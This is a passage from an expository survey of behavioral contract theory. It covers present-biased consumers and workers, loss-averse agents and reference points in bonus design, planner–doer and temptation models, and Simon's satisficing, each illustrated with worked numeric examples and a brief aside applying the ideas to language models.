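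Their consumer wants to spread his income over time and signs with one of several competing firms. The table scales up their three-period example to a total income of 9. The interest rate is zero, β = 1/2, δ = 1, and consuming c gives a utility of √c.

| Consumer | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Total utility, without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.20 |
| Naive, as he plans | 4 | 0 | 25 | 7.00 |
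| Naive, as it turns out | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5.00 |
| Sophisticated | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.90 |

The firm can promise 25 out of an income of 9 because it knows that the consumer will not wait to collect it. In period 2, his bias halves the utility of the 25 from 5 to 2.5. Taking 4 now and 1 later also gives him 2 + 1/2 = 2.5, so the firm can get him to switch with a negligible extra payment. By then, his mistaken belief that he would wait for the 25 has already led him to save more in period 1, consuming only 4 when a sophisticated consumer takes 6.

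With more periods, the naive consumer makes the same choice at each date and keeps putting off the period of low consumption. His consumption therefore stays level until the last period, when it falls. If he earns 3 per period, the loss falls from 3.8% of the best attainable utility over three periods to 0.4% over thirty. When later periods are discounted enough to keep lifetime utility finite, the total loss also shrinks to zero as the horizon grows. A sophisticated consumer's loss does not, because he commits in advance but still takes too much in the first period. Over a long horizon, a naive consumer would therefore be worse off if he learned his true β.

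*Corrigendum* (Citanna, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2023) adds a condition that the original paper missed. The theorem describes what happens in equilibrium, but an equilibrium may not exist. If utility has an upper limit and the consumer's income is high, firms may be unable to promise enough future utility to make the scheme work. Whatever contract is on offer, a firm can then profit by moving more of the promised consumption into the future, so no equilibrium exists. An equilibrium always exists if utility has no upper limit, but the 2020 version of the theorem assumed that it had one.

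The result depends on several other assumptions:

- **Firms know β.** If they do not, a more patient consumer can choose a contract meant for a less patient one, wait, and collect the 25. Firms protect themselves by offering everyone except the most patient consumers contracts with too little saving, however long the horizon.
- **The consumer deals with one firm at a time.** Otherwise he could borrow elsewhere to get through the lean period and then collect the promised amount. Firms would stop making such promises, and he would lose the saving they encourage.
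- **The contract is about consumption.** When it covers effort on a task with a deadline, Gottlieb and Zhang find that the waste persists.

With effort, the naive agent always expects to finish the task in the next period. Each time, he does a little and postpones the rest. Suppose he has to supply 7 units of effort over three periods, effort e costs him e²/2, and β and δ are as before. He supplies 1, then 2, then 4, at a total cost of 10.5, whereas an even split would cost about 8.2. A longer deadline does not help, because his effort doubles each period, so he always does more than half of the work in the last one.

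If a single firm makes the offer, the waste still disappears over a long horizon, but the consumer, like the worker, ends up worse off than if he had taken his outside option.

### Tasks as networks of steps

A principal may offer only a reward for finishing a task with several steps, rather than an elaborate menu. Kleinberg and colleagues represent such a task as a network. Each node is a stage of the work, each link is a step with a cost, and the agent moves from the start to the goal without returning to an earlier stage. At every node he multiplies the cost of the next step by b, which is 1/β in the earlier notation, and counts all later costs at their true size. He continues only if the reward is at least as large as the total cost he perceives.

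Suppose b = 2 and the task has two steps with a total cost of 9.

| Cost of the steps | Perceived cost at the start | Perceived cost after the first step | Smallest reward that gets the task done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, then 7 | 2 × 2 + 7 = 11 | 2 × 7 = 14 | 14 |
| 3, then 6 | 2 × 3 + 6 = 12 | 2 × 6 = 12 | 12 |

The reward has to be large enough to keep the agent working when the remaining work seems most burdensome. Moving one unit of work from the second step to the first therefore saves the principal 2, although the total work is unchanged. No other division into two steps requires a smaller reward. A single step of 9 would require a reward of 18, while three steps of about 1.3, 2.6 and 5.1 would require only about 10.3.

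If the principal offers 13 for the 2-then-7 version, the naive agent starts, because the whole task feels like 11 to him. He expects the second step to feel like 7, but when he gets there it feels like 14 and he quits. He has spent 2 and earned nothing, and the principal keeps any benefit of the first step without paying for it. The sophisticated agent foresees that he would quit, so he never starts.

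A larger reward can also deter a sophisticated agent. In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' examples, again with b = 2, the agent first takes a step that costs 3. He can then finish immediately for 3, or wait at no cost and finish later for 5. If the reward is 9, he knows he would never finish late, because the cost of 5 would feel like 10 when the time came. He would therefore finish promptly, so the task seems to cost 2 × 3 + 3 = 9 at the start, and he accepts it. If the reward is 10, he would be willing to finish late, so he knows he would wait. The task then seems to cost 2 × 3 + 5 = 11, and he refuses it. At a reward of 11 he accepts again, but he finishes late, at a higher total cost.

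If the agent has to reach the goal, sophistication limits the extra cost caused by present bias. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated agent's total cost is at most b times the lowest possible, whereas a naive agent's can grow exponentially with the size of the network. If the report from the previous section becomes 1.5 times as costly each day, a naive agent with b = 2 who can delay ten times will delay all ten times, raising the cost to about 58 times the original. The advantage reverses when each step brings a reward instead of a cost. A naive agent always collects at least 1/b of the best possible total, but a sophisticated one may collect only a tiny fraction of it.

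The principal can also remove options. The smallest network that still motivates a sophisticated agent is always a single path, so she loses nothing by deleting every path except the best one. In the example with the late finish, she could pay 9 and be sure the task gets done if she removed the option to wait.

### What the selves have in common

These models treat the agent as a series of decision-making selves, which Kleinberg and colleagues describe as copies that each hand control to the next. All the copies face the same costs and rewards, have the same bias and care about what happens to later copies. They differ only in which date or step counts as "now".

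Gottlieb and Zhang rely on this similarity to measure welfare. The selves disagree only about how much weight the current period deserves, and each period gets extra weight from just one of them. Gottlieb and Zhang therefore judge outcomes by the agent's preferences about all other periods. If impatience instead rises gradually as a date approaches, the selves disagree about many periods at once, and Gottlieb and Zhang acknowledge that the right measure of welfare is no longer obvious.

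The agents in these models need little memory. In the network, the current node contains everything about the past that matters, and effort already spent does not affect what the agent does next. The worker needs to know which contract he is on and what his employer has promised, but he does not have to learn from his own record. A naive worker who has postponed probation nineteen times still expects to start it next year.

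The employer's calculation depends on this continuity. She lowers the worker's pay this year by promising a reward to the self he will be next year, and she sets the cost of probation at exactly the level that will make him postpone it. If his values also changed from year to year, or if he no longer cared about rewards to his later selves, she could not work out that level.

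## Theory: pay schemes for loss-averse agents

Present bias makes an agent's preferences depend on the date, while loss aversion makes them depend on a reference point, the amount against which he judges his pay. A wage below it feels like a loss and a wage above it feels like a gain, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. *Incentive Design under Loss Aversion* (de Meza and Webb, 2006) cites an experiment in which people would pay $5.60 on average for a 50% chance of winning $20, but wanted $10.87 to give up the same chance.

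Kőszegi writes this as a formula that he developed with Matthew Rabin. An agent with reference point r who receives a wage w has a utility of

- w + η(w − r) if w is at least r;
- w + ηλ(w − r) if w is below r.

Here η is the weight the agent puts on gains and losses in themselves, and λ > 1 is his degree of loss aversion. With η = 1 and λ = 2, each unit above the reference point adds 2 to his utility and each unit below it subtracts 3.

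### Expectations as the reference point

Kőszegi and Rabin derive r from the agent's expectations, meaning all the wages he might receive and their true probabilities. The agent compares the wage he gets with each wage he could have had. Suppose he expects either 0 or 100 with equal probability and gets 50. He feels a gain of 50 over the 0 and a loss of 50 against the 100, so his utility is 50 + ½ × 50 − ½ × 2 × 50 = 25.

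Uncertain pay therefore makes the agent worse off on average. Suppose two of the possible wages have probabilities p and q. Getting the lower wage when he could have had the higher one is a loss, and getting the higher wage when he could have had the lower one is a gain. Both comparisons have weight pq, but the loss counts λ times as much as the gain, so each pair of wages lowers his expected utility by η(λ − 1) × pq × the gap between them. The sum over all pairs can be called the gain–loss penalty.

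A loss-averse agent wants compensation even for slight variations in pay. The cost of this compensation is proportional to the gap in pay, so halving the gap halves the cost. For a standard risk-averse agent, halving a small gap cuts the cost to about a quarter, so slight variations cost almost nothing.

### Why a single bonus is cheapest

Herweg, Müller and Weinschenk (2010) used this property to explain why many employers pay a salary plus one fixed bonus. Kőszegi illustrates their result with three levels of output.

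| Effort | Chance of low output | Chance of medium output | Chance of high output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| High | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Suppose high effort costs the agent 10, low effort costs nothing, his best alternative is worth 10, η = 1 and λ = 2. The principal wants high effort and pays w_L, w_M or w_H for low, medium or high output. Under high effort each pair of wages has a weight of 1/9, and the three gaps add up to twice the distance from w_L to w_H. Under low effort only w_L and w_M can occur, at a gain–loss cost of (2/9)(w_M − w_L). The two constraints become

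- participation: (w_L + w_M + w_H)/3 − (2/9)(w_H − w_L) ≥ 20;
- incentive: (w_H − w_L)/3 − (2/9)(w_H − w_M) ≥ 10.

If she pays one bonus b for medium or high output, the incentive constraint is b/3 ≥ 10, so b is 30. The participation constraint is then w_L + (4/9) × 30 ≥ 20, so base pay is 6.7. If pay instead rises by d from each output level to the next, the incentive constraint is (4/9)d ≥ 10, so d is 22.5 and base pay is 7.5. If she pays a bonus only for high output, the constraint is b/9 ≥ 10, so the bonus is 90 and base pay is 10.

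| Scheme | Pay for low, medium and high output | Gain–loss cost under high effort | Gain–loss cost under low effort | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for medium or high output | 6.7, 36.7, 36.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 26.7 |
| Evenly graded pay | 7.5, 30, 52.5 | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| Bonus for high output only | 10, 10, 100 | 20 | 0 | 40 |

An agent without loss aversion would cost 20 under any pay scheme that averages 20 and has a gap of at least 30 between the lowest and highest payments, such as 5, 20 and 35.

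The bonus for high output only is expensive because an agent who shirks under it knows what he will earn, while one who works hard risks disappointment. The principal has to compensate him for that risk as well as for the effort. With a bonus for medium or high output, effort raises his chance of the bonus from 1/3 to 2/3, so he faces the same uncertainty whether he works hard or shirks.

Kőszegi proves that any scheme with a medium wage below the high one can be improved. Suppose the principal starts with evenly graded pay of 7.5, 30 and 52.5, then raises the medium wage by 15 and cuts the other two by 7.5, so that pay becomes 0, 45 and 45. Expected pay is still 30 and the gain–loss cost is still 10, but high effort now gains the agent 15 before the cost of effort, and 10 would be enough to motivate it. The principal can therefore narrow the gap between the low wage and the other two from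 45 to 30. This lowers the gain–loss cost to 6.7, and she can reduce expected pay by the difference.

This bonus is 30 for every λ, so the principal can set it without knowing λ. Only the base pay depends on λ, because expected pay is 20 + 6.7(λ − 1). A bonus paid only for high output is much more sensitive to λ. At λ = 2.5, no such bonus, however large, motivates the agent.

When losses weigh more heavily, the formula awkwardly implies that an agent may turn down a free chance of winning. De Meza and Webb report that people commonly weigh a loss two to four times as heavily as an equal gain, or more. With η = 1, even a ratio of two requires λ = 3. An agent with these values would turn down a free 40% chance of winning 100, because its average payoff is 40 and its expected gain–loss utility is −48.

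### Pay that ignores information

Holmström's formula uses the ratio f_L/f_H, which is a result's likelihood under low effort divided by its likelihood under high effort. In this example, the ratio is 2 for low output, 1 for medium and 0 for high, so a standard risk-averse agent gets three different wages. If his utility is logarithmic, the best scheme raises his wage in equal steps from low to high output. The general rule, known as the informativeness principle, is that pay should depend on every signal that reveals something about effort. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2016), in *Moral Hazard*, consider it perhaps the most important result in the field.

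The best contract for the loss-averse agent breaks this rule. It pays the full bonus for medium output, which is equally likely whether or not he works hard and so is no evidence of his effort. It pays nothing more for high output, even though high output proves that he worked hard.

Loss aversion also changes when the principal should pay. Macera's *Intertemporal incentives under loss aversion* studies an agent who feels gains and losses as soon as his expectations about present or future wages change. Under mild conditions, the principal pays him a fixed wage now and makes only his later pay uncertain, rather than spreading the reward for a good year over that year and later ones, as she would without loss aversion.

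### Past income and other reference points

All of these results depend on the reference point, which is what the agent compares his wage with. De Meza and Webb call it the most problematic aspect of the theory behind loss aversion, and solve the contract problem for several different reference points.

One candidate is the income the agent is used to, which the new contract cannot change. The next table shows the solution to the three-output example with r fixed in advance and everything else unchanged, including an alternative worth 10.

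| Fixed reference point | Best pay for low, medium and high output | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10, 10, 25 | 15 |
| 20 | 15, 20, 27.5 | 20.8 |
| 30 | 20, 30, 30 | 26.7 |

An agent used to an income of 10 should get a bonus for high output, and one used to 30 should lose pay for low output. For an agent used to an income between these, the principal should do both. A single bonus for medium or high output is no longer best, since it would cost 21.1. De Meza and Webb find the same pattern in a more general model, in which pay is often flat at the reference income over some range of results, which can lie at the bottom, in the middle or at the top. If the agent also seeks risk below his reference income, the best scheme may be a fixed wage with dismissal below some level of performance.

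A fixed reference point is implausible if the new job offers very different pay, so de Meza and Webb also consider reference points that look forward. One is the certainty equivalent, the sure income that the agent would value as much as his risky pay. But a manager who earns $1 million 99 times out of 100 and $2 million otherwise would then feel a loss almost every time. De Meza and Webb prefer the median, under which he feels a loss only if he was more likely than not to earn more. Under the best scheme, pay is then flat over a range of results that ends at the median, and jumps just above it. If the agent is loss-averse enough, pay is flat for every result below the median.

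When the reference point is median pay, it depends on how hard the target is to reach. If almost nobody earns a $10,000 bonus on top of a $100,000 salary, the reference point is the salary. If 70% earn it, the reference point is $110,000, and missing the bonus feels like a loss.

De Meza and Webb find some support for the median as the reference point in an experiment by Coelho and colleagues. Participants estimated their chance of winning a prize for a task and named the sure sum they considered as good as that chance. The more confident they were, the smaller this sum was relative to their expected winnings. A median reference point can explain this, because only people who expect to win then feel failure as a loss. Using past income or the certainty equivalent as the reference point predicts the opposite. So does the Kőszegi–Rabin formula, which with η = 1 and λ = 2 values a chance p of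 a prize at p times its expected value. The evidence is weak because errors in the participants' estimates could produce the same pattern, since anyone who overstates his chances will seem to accept too little.

*Incentive Design for Reference-Dependent Preferences* concludes that the optimal contract includes a bonus under all the most common rules for the reference point. The principal still has to decide how large the bonus should be and which results should earn it. Suppose she assumes a fixed reference of 20 and offers pay of 15, 20 or 27.5 depending on the result, but the agent compares his pay with what he expects. High effort then gives him a utility of 8.1 and low effort 15.6, so he takes the job and shirks.

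### The contract as the reference point

A contract can determine what the parties feel they deserve. In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Hart and Moore (2008) consider a buyer and a seller who agree on terms when both have many possible partners, but trade later, when each depends on the other. A court can enforce the letter of the contract but not its spirit. For instance, a caterer has to deliver the wedding cake but can skimp on the ingredients.

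In their model, each side feels entitled to the best outcome the contract allows. A side that gets less feels aggrieved and retaliates by performing worse, which costs the other side θ for each unit of grievance. Suppose the good is worth 100 to the buyer, costs the seller nothing and has no agreed price. If they settle on 60, the buyer has a grievance of 60 over not paying 0, and the seller has a grievance of 40 over not getting 100. Retaliation then destroys 100θ of value, as it would at any other price between 0 and 100. Fixing the price in advance avoids this loss because neither side can then feel entitled to a different price.

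A fixed price can also prevent worthwhile trades. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost could be 9 and 0, 20 and 10, or 20 and 0. A price of 9 rules out trade in the second case, and a price of 10 rules it out in the first. A contract that allows any price from 9 to 10 makes trade possible in all three cases, but in the third the buyer and seller argue over where in that range to set the price and lose θ. Fixing the price at 10 is better if the first case is less than θ/9 times as likely as the third.

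Hart and Moore conceded that no single experiment supported exactly their assumptions. Hart, Fehr and Zehnder (2011) then tested the idea in an experimental paper, also titled *Contracts as Reference Points*, and found much more retaliation under flexible contracts than under rigid ones. Under standard assumptions, the flexible contracts would have been better.

Kőszegi describes a model by Herweg and Schmidt (2012) in which the contract is also the reference point, so both sides compare later terms with the ones they signed. If they raise the price by 10, the seller feels a gain of 10 and the buyer feels a loss that counts as 20 (again with η = 1 and λ = 2), a net loss of 10. They therefore stick to terms that no longer suit them, and may do better with no contract at all. Precise terms, which prevent quarrels in Hart and Moore's model, can do harm in this one by discouraging useful changes.

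### When the wording sets the reference point

A contract that pays 20 for low output and 30 for medium or high output can be described as base pay of 20 with a bonus of 10, or as base pay of 30 with a deduction of 10. An agent whose reference point is his rational expectations treats the two descriptions alike. If his reference point is instead the stated base pay, he treats the bonus as a gain and the deduction as a loss.

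With the deduction, his utility is 0 after low output and 30 otherwise. High effort lowers the chance of low output by 1/3, which is worth 10 to him and just offsets the effort, so he works hard. With the bonus, his utility is 20 or 40, so high effort is worth only 6.7 and he shirks. But he values the job more with the bonus, at 26.7 instead of 10. The principal would therefore like to describe the pay as a bonus when recruiting him and as a deduction when motivating him. This conflict matters for field trials of loss-framed pay.

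If the principal writes the terms herself and knows which reference point each wording produces, she can choose the pay and the wording together. She cannot do this if other people write part of what the agent reads, as users do when they send requests to a language model. Pay of 10, 10 and 25 is best when the agent's reference point is 10, but an agent whose reference point is 30 refuses it.

A principal who knows only that the reference lies between 10 and 30 can offer 18, 30 and 33. The agent accepts and works hard wherever in that range his reference lies, for expected pay of 27. But when the reference is 10, she still pays 27, although 15 would have been enough. No single scheme is best for every wording, and a wording that moved the reference above 30 would make the agent refuse this one too. She could not learn how far the wording can move a language model's reference point by measuring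 the model's λ.

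## Theory: contracts for an agent made of several selves

A present-biased agent is a series of selves who differ only in which date they treat as the present. *Renegotiation and Dynamic Inconsistency* (Cetemen, Feng and Urgun, 2022) models the principal this way too. Other models divide the agent into selves who want different things at the same moment. Economists use these models to describe people who know what is best for them, are tempted by something else, and sometimes resist.

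These models belong to three families, which differ in how the agent's patient side can influence what he does. In planner–doer models, it can only set rules in advance. In costly-control models, it can overrule an impulse on the spot, but doing so lowers the agent's utility. In cue-triggered models, it has full control until a cue puts the impulsive side in control.

The same job can illustrate all three. Working is worth 10 to the agent's patient self and shirking is worth 4, but his impulsive self gets 5 more from shirking than from working. The principal wants him to work.

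### Planners and doers

Thaler and Shefrin introduced the planner–doer model in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1981). A working paper with the same title (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978) describes a person spreading income over T periods as an organization with T + 1 members. Each period has its own doer, who controls that period's spending and cares only about his own satisfaction, Z_t. The planner cares about all the doers and maximizes V(Z₁, …, Z_T). Every doer wants to spend more, but they share one budget. The planner is therefore like a principal whose agents are his own future selves.

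A standard consumer can't gain by limiting his own options, but a planner can. Shefrin and Thaler give the example of the Christmas club, a savings scheme that stayed popular even though it paid no interest for many years. They argue that changing tastes alone don't explain such behavior. Someone who at three in the afternoon wants fish for dinner, but will want meat by dinnertime, has no reason to buy the fish unless he thinks his afternoon preference is the right one. In their model, the planner's preferences count as the right ones.

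The planner's rules can be simple. *A Review of Economic Dual-Self Modelling* (Embrey, 2019) cites work by Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) in which only the self who spends the money knows how pressing current needs are. In many such cases, the best rule is to require a minimum level of saving.

In the example, the doer shirks whenever he can. A bonus that arrives next month has no effect on him, however large. The principal has to pay him 5 on the spot or make shirking impossible. The planner would welcome the second solution, which raises the value of the job from 4 to 10.

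### Paying to resist temptation

In *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006), a patient long-run self can intervene at the moment of choice. In each period, it decides how much self-control to exert, which changes the preferences of a short-run self and lowers the utility of both. The short-run self then acts. Both selves value the present in the same way, but the short-run self ignores the future. In the simplest version, self-control lowers utility by γ times the short-run utility that the agent gives up.

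Resisting the urge to shirk therefore reduces the agent's payoff by 5γ. If γ = 1, working is worth 10 − 5 = 5 to him, which is more than the 4 he gets from shirking, so he works. If γ = 1.5, working is worth 2.5 and he shirks. The principal can add 1.5 to the pay for work, which makes him indifferent, or she can remove the option to shirk, so that he has no temptation to resist.

The bonus of 1.5 assumes that the short-run self ignores it because it comes later. If that self feels the bonus at once, 0.6 is enough, because it also reduces the temptation from 5 to 4.4, and 10.6 − 1.5 × 4.4 = 4. As γ rises, the deferred bonus grows without limit, while the immediate one approaches 5, the amount the doer required.

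Removing a temptation helps even an agent who would have resisted it. At γ = 1 he works whether or not he can shirk, but the job is worth 5 to him if he can and 10 if he cannot. If his best alternative is worth 7, he refuses the job unless the principal removes the temptation or pays him 2 more. A sophisticated present-biased agent gains nothing from losing an option he would never take.

Gul and Pesendorfer's model of 2001 leads to much the same formula without a second self. It describes one person's preferences over menus, meaning sets of options from which he will choose later. The value of a menu X is

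max over x in X of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in X of v(y)

where u is the value he would put on an option if he could commit to it in advance, and v measures how much it tempts him. In the example, u is 10 for work and 4 for shirking, and v is 0 for work and 5γ for shirking. Gul and Pesendorfer let v take any form, whereas Fudenberg and Levine tie it to the short-run self's satisfaction.

In Fudenberg and Levine's model, a choice that affects only the future requires almost no self-control, because the short-run self is indifferent to it. The agent may therefore prefer two units in period 3 to one in period 2, yet take one unit today instead of two tomorrow. For the same reason, the long-run self needs almost no self-control to sign a contract for future work.

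### Cues that switch control

According to Embrey's summary of Bernheim and Rangel's 2004 model of addiction, a person in a "cold" state chooses how to live. This choice and his past drug use determine how likely he is to meet a cue that puts him in a "hot" state, in which he always takes the drug. Fudenberg and Levine describe the cost of self-control in this model as zero in the cold state and infinite in the hot one.

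Suppose that, on 30% of days, a message from a friend makes the agent in the example shirk, and that on other days he works without any struggle. The job is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 to him. A bonus can affect what he does before the message arrives, but not after. Suppose he could halve the number of days he shirks by leaving his phone at home, which costs him 1 a day in inconvenience. He would gain only 0.15 × 6 = 0.9 a day, so he takes the phone with him. A bonus of 0.67 for each day's work raises this gain to 1, and he leaves the phone at home.

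Bernheim and Rangel reject the idea that the hot state is a second self. They regard what an addict does in that state as a mistake that reveals nothing about his preferences. Embrey disagrees, arguing that preferences can depend on the situation. Behavior that varies with cues isn't enough to show who is right. Fudenberg and Levine describe a model by Laibson (2001) in which a single, fully rational person may come to indulge only when a green light is on, because his past behavior under each light affects how much he enjoys indulging under it.

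### A principal with a tempted agent

*On incentives, temptation and self-control* (Woźny, 2015) solves the standard moral hazard problem for an agent with Gul-Pesendorfer preferences. Low effort tempts the agent. The principal can't change his options directly, but the pay she offers affects how tempting low effort is.

Suppose a wage of w gives the agent a utility of √w, and his best alternative gives him a utility of 8.5. High effort leads to a good result with probability 1/2, and low effort with probability 1/4. High effort lowers his utility by 1 in his calm judgment, but it feels like a loss of 3 when he is tempted. Let D be his utility from the wage after a good result minus his utility from the wage after a bad one. High effort raises his chance of the better wage by 1/4, so when he is tempted it feels like a net loss of 3 − D/4. Self-control lowers his utility by α times this amount,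 where α measures the strength of the temptation.

Let α = 1. The incentive constraint then requires D to be at least 8. The participation constraint requires the average utility of the agent's pay to cover his alternative, his effort and his cost of self-control.

| D | Wage after a bad result | Wage after a good result | Cost of self-control | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 156.25 | 156.25 | 3 | 156.25 |
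| 8 | 42.25 | 210.25 | 1 | 126.25 |
| 10 | 25 | 225 | 0.5 | 125 |
| 12 | 12.25 | 240.25 | 0 | 126.25 |

A larger D exposes the agent to more risk, so the principal has to pay him more for bearing it. But it also makes low effort less tempting, so she has less self-control to compensate him for. As D rises from 8 to 10, this saving is larger than the extra pay for risk, so she chooses D = 10 although 8 would be enough to make him work. The incentive constraint therefore does not bind. Even if she could enforce high effort, she would offer D = 10, because flat pay would cost her 156.25. With a standard agent, she would use a D of 4, the smallest that motivates him, and pay 94.25 on average. If she could enforce the standard agent's effort, she would pay him a flat wage.

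In the notation of Holmström's formula, Woźny's condition for the best wage is

1/u′(s(x)) = κ + [ακ + (1 + α)μ] × [1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)]

Without temptation, α is 0 and this is the standard formula. With temptation, pay depends on results even if the incentive constraint does not bind and μ is 0.

Woźny concludes that the principal never gains by reducing the cost of self-control to zero. This is true in the table but not in general. If α = 2 and everything else stays the same, her cheapest choice is D = 12, at which high effort is just as tempting to the agent as low effort. Woźny overlooks this borderline case.

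### Why deferred pay can make temptation worse

When a contract lasts several years, the principal normally spreads the reward for a good year over later ones. Woźny (2017), in *Repeated moral hazard with costly self control*, finds that the principal should defer less of the reward if low effort tempts the agent. In his model, only current pay can offset a current temptation, so moving part of a bonus to next year raises the cost of self-control today. In the earlier example with γ = 1.5, an immediate bonus of 0.6 is just enough to make the agent work. If the principal defers it, the cost of resisting rises from 6.6 to 7.5 and the agent shirks.

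With logarithmic utility, the average second-year wage should equal the first-year wage for a standard agent and be lower for a present-biased agent. For a tempted agent, it should be lower than the first-year wage after a good first-year result and higher after a bad one. If the temptation is strong enough, the first year's incentive constraint stops binding and second-year pay no longer depends on the first-year result. A series of one-year contracts then does as well as a long-term contract.

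Woźny contrasts his result with European Union rules that call for banks to defer bonuses. In his model, however, the agent is tempted to make too little effort, while the rules were meant to stop bankers from pursuing short-term goals. Deferring bonuses may still help if bankers work hard at the wrong things.

### One unusual utility function?

Critics can object that the extra selves are unnecessary. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the game between their selves has the same outcome as a single optimization problem. In the example, the agent behaves as if working were worth 10 and shirking 4 + 5γ. Someone who sees only whether he works could describe him with that utility function. Embrey notes that, in general, planner–doer and costly-control models are formally equivalent to some model with a single self.

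But the single function may have to rank menus instead of outcomes. At γ = 1, the agent works even when he can shirk, but he values the job at 5 if he can shirk and 10 if he can't. A principal who knew only how he ranks outcomes would not know which job he would accept.

If the cost of self-control rises more than proportionally with the temptation, even his choice of action can depend on options he does not take. Suppose that resisting a temptation of size x has a cost of x²/5, and that he can also do light work, which is worth 6.5 to his long-run self and gives his short-run self 3 more than full work does.

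| Options | Value of full work | Value of light work | Value of shirking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full or light work | 10 − 1.8 = 8.2 | 6.5 | – | Full work |
| Full work, light work or shirking | 10 − 5 = 5 | 6.5 − 0.8 = 5.7 | 4 | Light work |

He switches from full work to light work when shirking is possible, although he never shirks. No fixed ranking of the three actions can produce this pattern. With a proportional cost and γ = 1, he would choose full work in both cases. Fudenberg and Levine show that a rising cost can also explain an example by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in which someone prefers broccoli to frozen yogurt but takes the yogurt when ice cream is also available.

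Fudenberg and Levine's evidence for a rising cost comes mainly from an experiment by Shiv and Fedorikhin (1999), in which people memorized a number and then chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. When the desserts were real, 63% of those remembering seven digits chose cake, compared with 41% of those remembering two. With photographs, the figures were 45% and 42%, and the difference was not significant. Fudenberg and Levine infer that memory and self-control draw on the same limited resource, so using more of it raises the cost of further control. They concede that a proportional cost would fit this experiment equally well if γ rose with the number of digits. Their *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs* also uses the rising cost to explain the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between lotteries that violates independence.

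The objection is correct when the agent's options are fixed and the cost is proportional, and the principal can then predict what he will do from one utility function. The several-selves model is more useful when she can also change his options, the timing of his pay or the demands on his attention.

### What the models keep fixed

All three families assume a known list of selves, usually two, and a rule for which one acts. The doer acts in his own period, the short-run self acts after the long-run self has set the short-run self's preferences, and the hot self acts when a cue appears. Usually one self (the planner, the long-run self or the person in the cold state) also signs the contract and provides the standard of welfare. Fudenberg and Levine defend using the long-run self as the standard on the grounds that he values each present moment just as the short-run selves do. They acknowledge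 that the right standard is less obvious when the selves disagree about the present too.

Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer's *Allocation among multiple selves* (2025) relaxes some of these assumptions in a model with three selves. An executive self called Ego divides a budget between an impulsive self, Hot, and a more sensible one, Cold. Ego cares only about how satisfied the other two are. Suppose Hot would spend 70% of the whole budget on chocolate and Cold would spend 40%. If Ego gives each of them half, Hot spends all of its half on chocolate and Cold spends none. Each makes a more extreme choice than it would alone because it is compensating for the other. Ego's weights on the two selves stay fixed, but Liu and colleagues cite a study by Cherchye and colleagues (2020) whose model lets the weights change over time. That study found that purchases of healthy food decline from January to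 December.

Most of these models also assume that the patient self fully understands the impulsive one, which Embrey considers unrealistic. He would rather give the patient self a probability of taking control that depends on the person and the situation. Fudenberg and Levine's *Timing and Self-Control* (2012) criticizes their earlier assumption that the cost of self-control does not depend on how much the agent has recently exerted, and instead gives the agent a stock of willpower that changes over time.

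A principal can allow for such changes if she knows what causes them. For example, if a tiring day raises γ from 1.5 to 1.6, she has to raise the deferred bonus from 1.5 to 2. But she cannot calculate a bonus for a self she does not know about. She also cannot rely on the self who signed the contract if the contract's wording can bring out a different self, as might happen with a language model that enacts several personas.

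## Theory: agents who stop at good enough

Present-biased and tempted agents still compare their options and take the one that ranks highest when they act. A satisficing agent instead looks at options one after another and takes the first that is good enough, so he may never find out which is best.

Herbert Simon proposed this model in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) because he saw no evidence that people carry out the calculations of expected utility theory when a choice is at all complex. In his simplest version, every outcome is either satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and the agent's aspiration level is the boundary between them. Someone selling a house might set his aspiration level at $15,000, so offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory. He would prefer the second if he could compare them, but Simon noted that offers often come one at a time, and the seller has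 to answer each before he sees the next.

Simon also tried the method on chess. Sixteen moves from the middle of a game can be played in about 10²⁴ ways. Because he looked only for clearly won positions, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of two test positions.

This procedure doesn't guarantee that a satisfactory option exists, or that there is only one. Simon suggested that aspirations rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when such options are hard to find. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, give the example of a seller who lowers the price he will accept after a series of low bids. He could instead keep his price and look for more buyers, which Simon expected of more persistent agents.

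An agent can have a separate aspiration for each thing he cares about, such as the price, size and location of a house. *Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (Selten 1996) develops this idea into a general model, which Selten first published with Heinz Sauermann in 1962. The agent has several goals, such as profit and market share, and Selten stresses that the agent has no utility function for trading them off. A principal can't always win over such an agent with money. For example, an agent who insists on free evenings won't take a job without them, however large the bonus.

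### Satisficing and optimal search

*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) divides later research on satisficing into two traditions. The first studies decisions under risk, where the agent knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and satisficing usually does worse than optimizing. The second studies problems that nobody can optimize, because some outcomes are unforeseeable or because, as in chess, there are too many possibilities to check. For these problems, a simple rule can do better than a complicated one.

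An agent who optimizes under risk may also use an aspiration level. Suppose a seller gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and each day of waiting costs him 2. If he holds an offer of R, waiting one more day improves it by (100 − R)²/200 on average. This equals 2 when R is 80, so his best policy is to accept the first offer of at least 80. If waiting cost 8 a day, his threshold would fall to 60. A seller who satisfices in Simon's sense might also start at 80, but he doesn't know the odds. He can't calculate a new threshold when the cost of waiting rises, so he lowers his price only after failing to sell.

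Used-car dealers seem to behave like the second seller. Artinger and colleagues report that nearly all the dealers in one study started with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals, usually by a set amount, until the car sold. A standard equilibrium model matched the average price and the spread of prices, but only the satisficing rule predicted how each dealer changed prices over time. The rule also explained why a dealer may ask different prices for two nearly identical cars. The one that has been on the lot longer has already had a price cut. Artinger and Gigerenzer carried out this study, so it is not independent support for their survey's argument.

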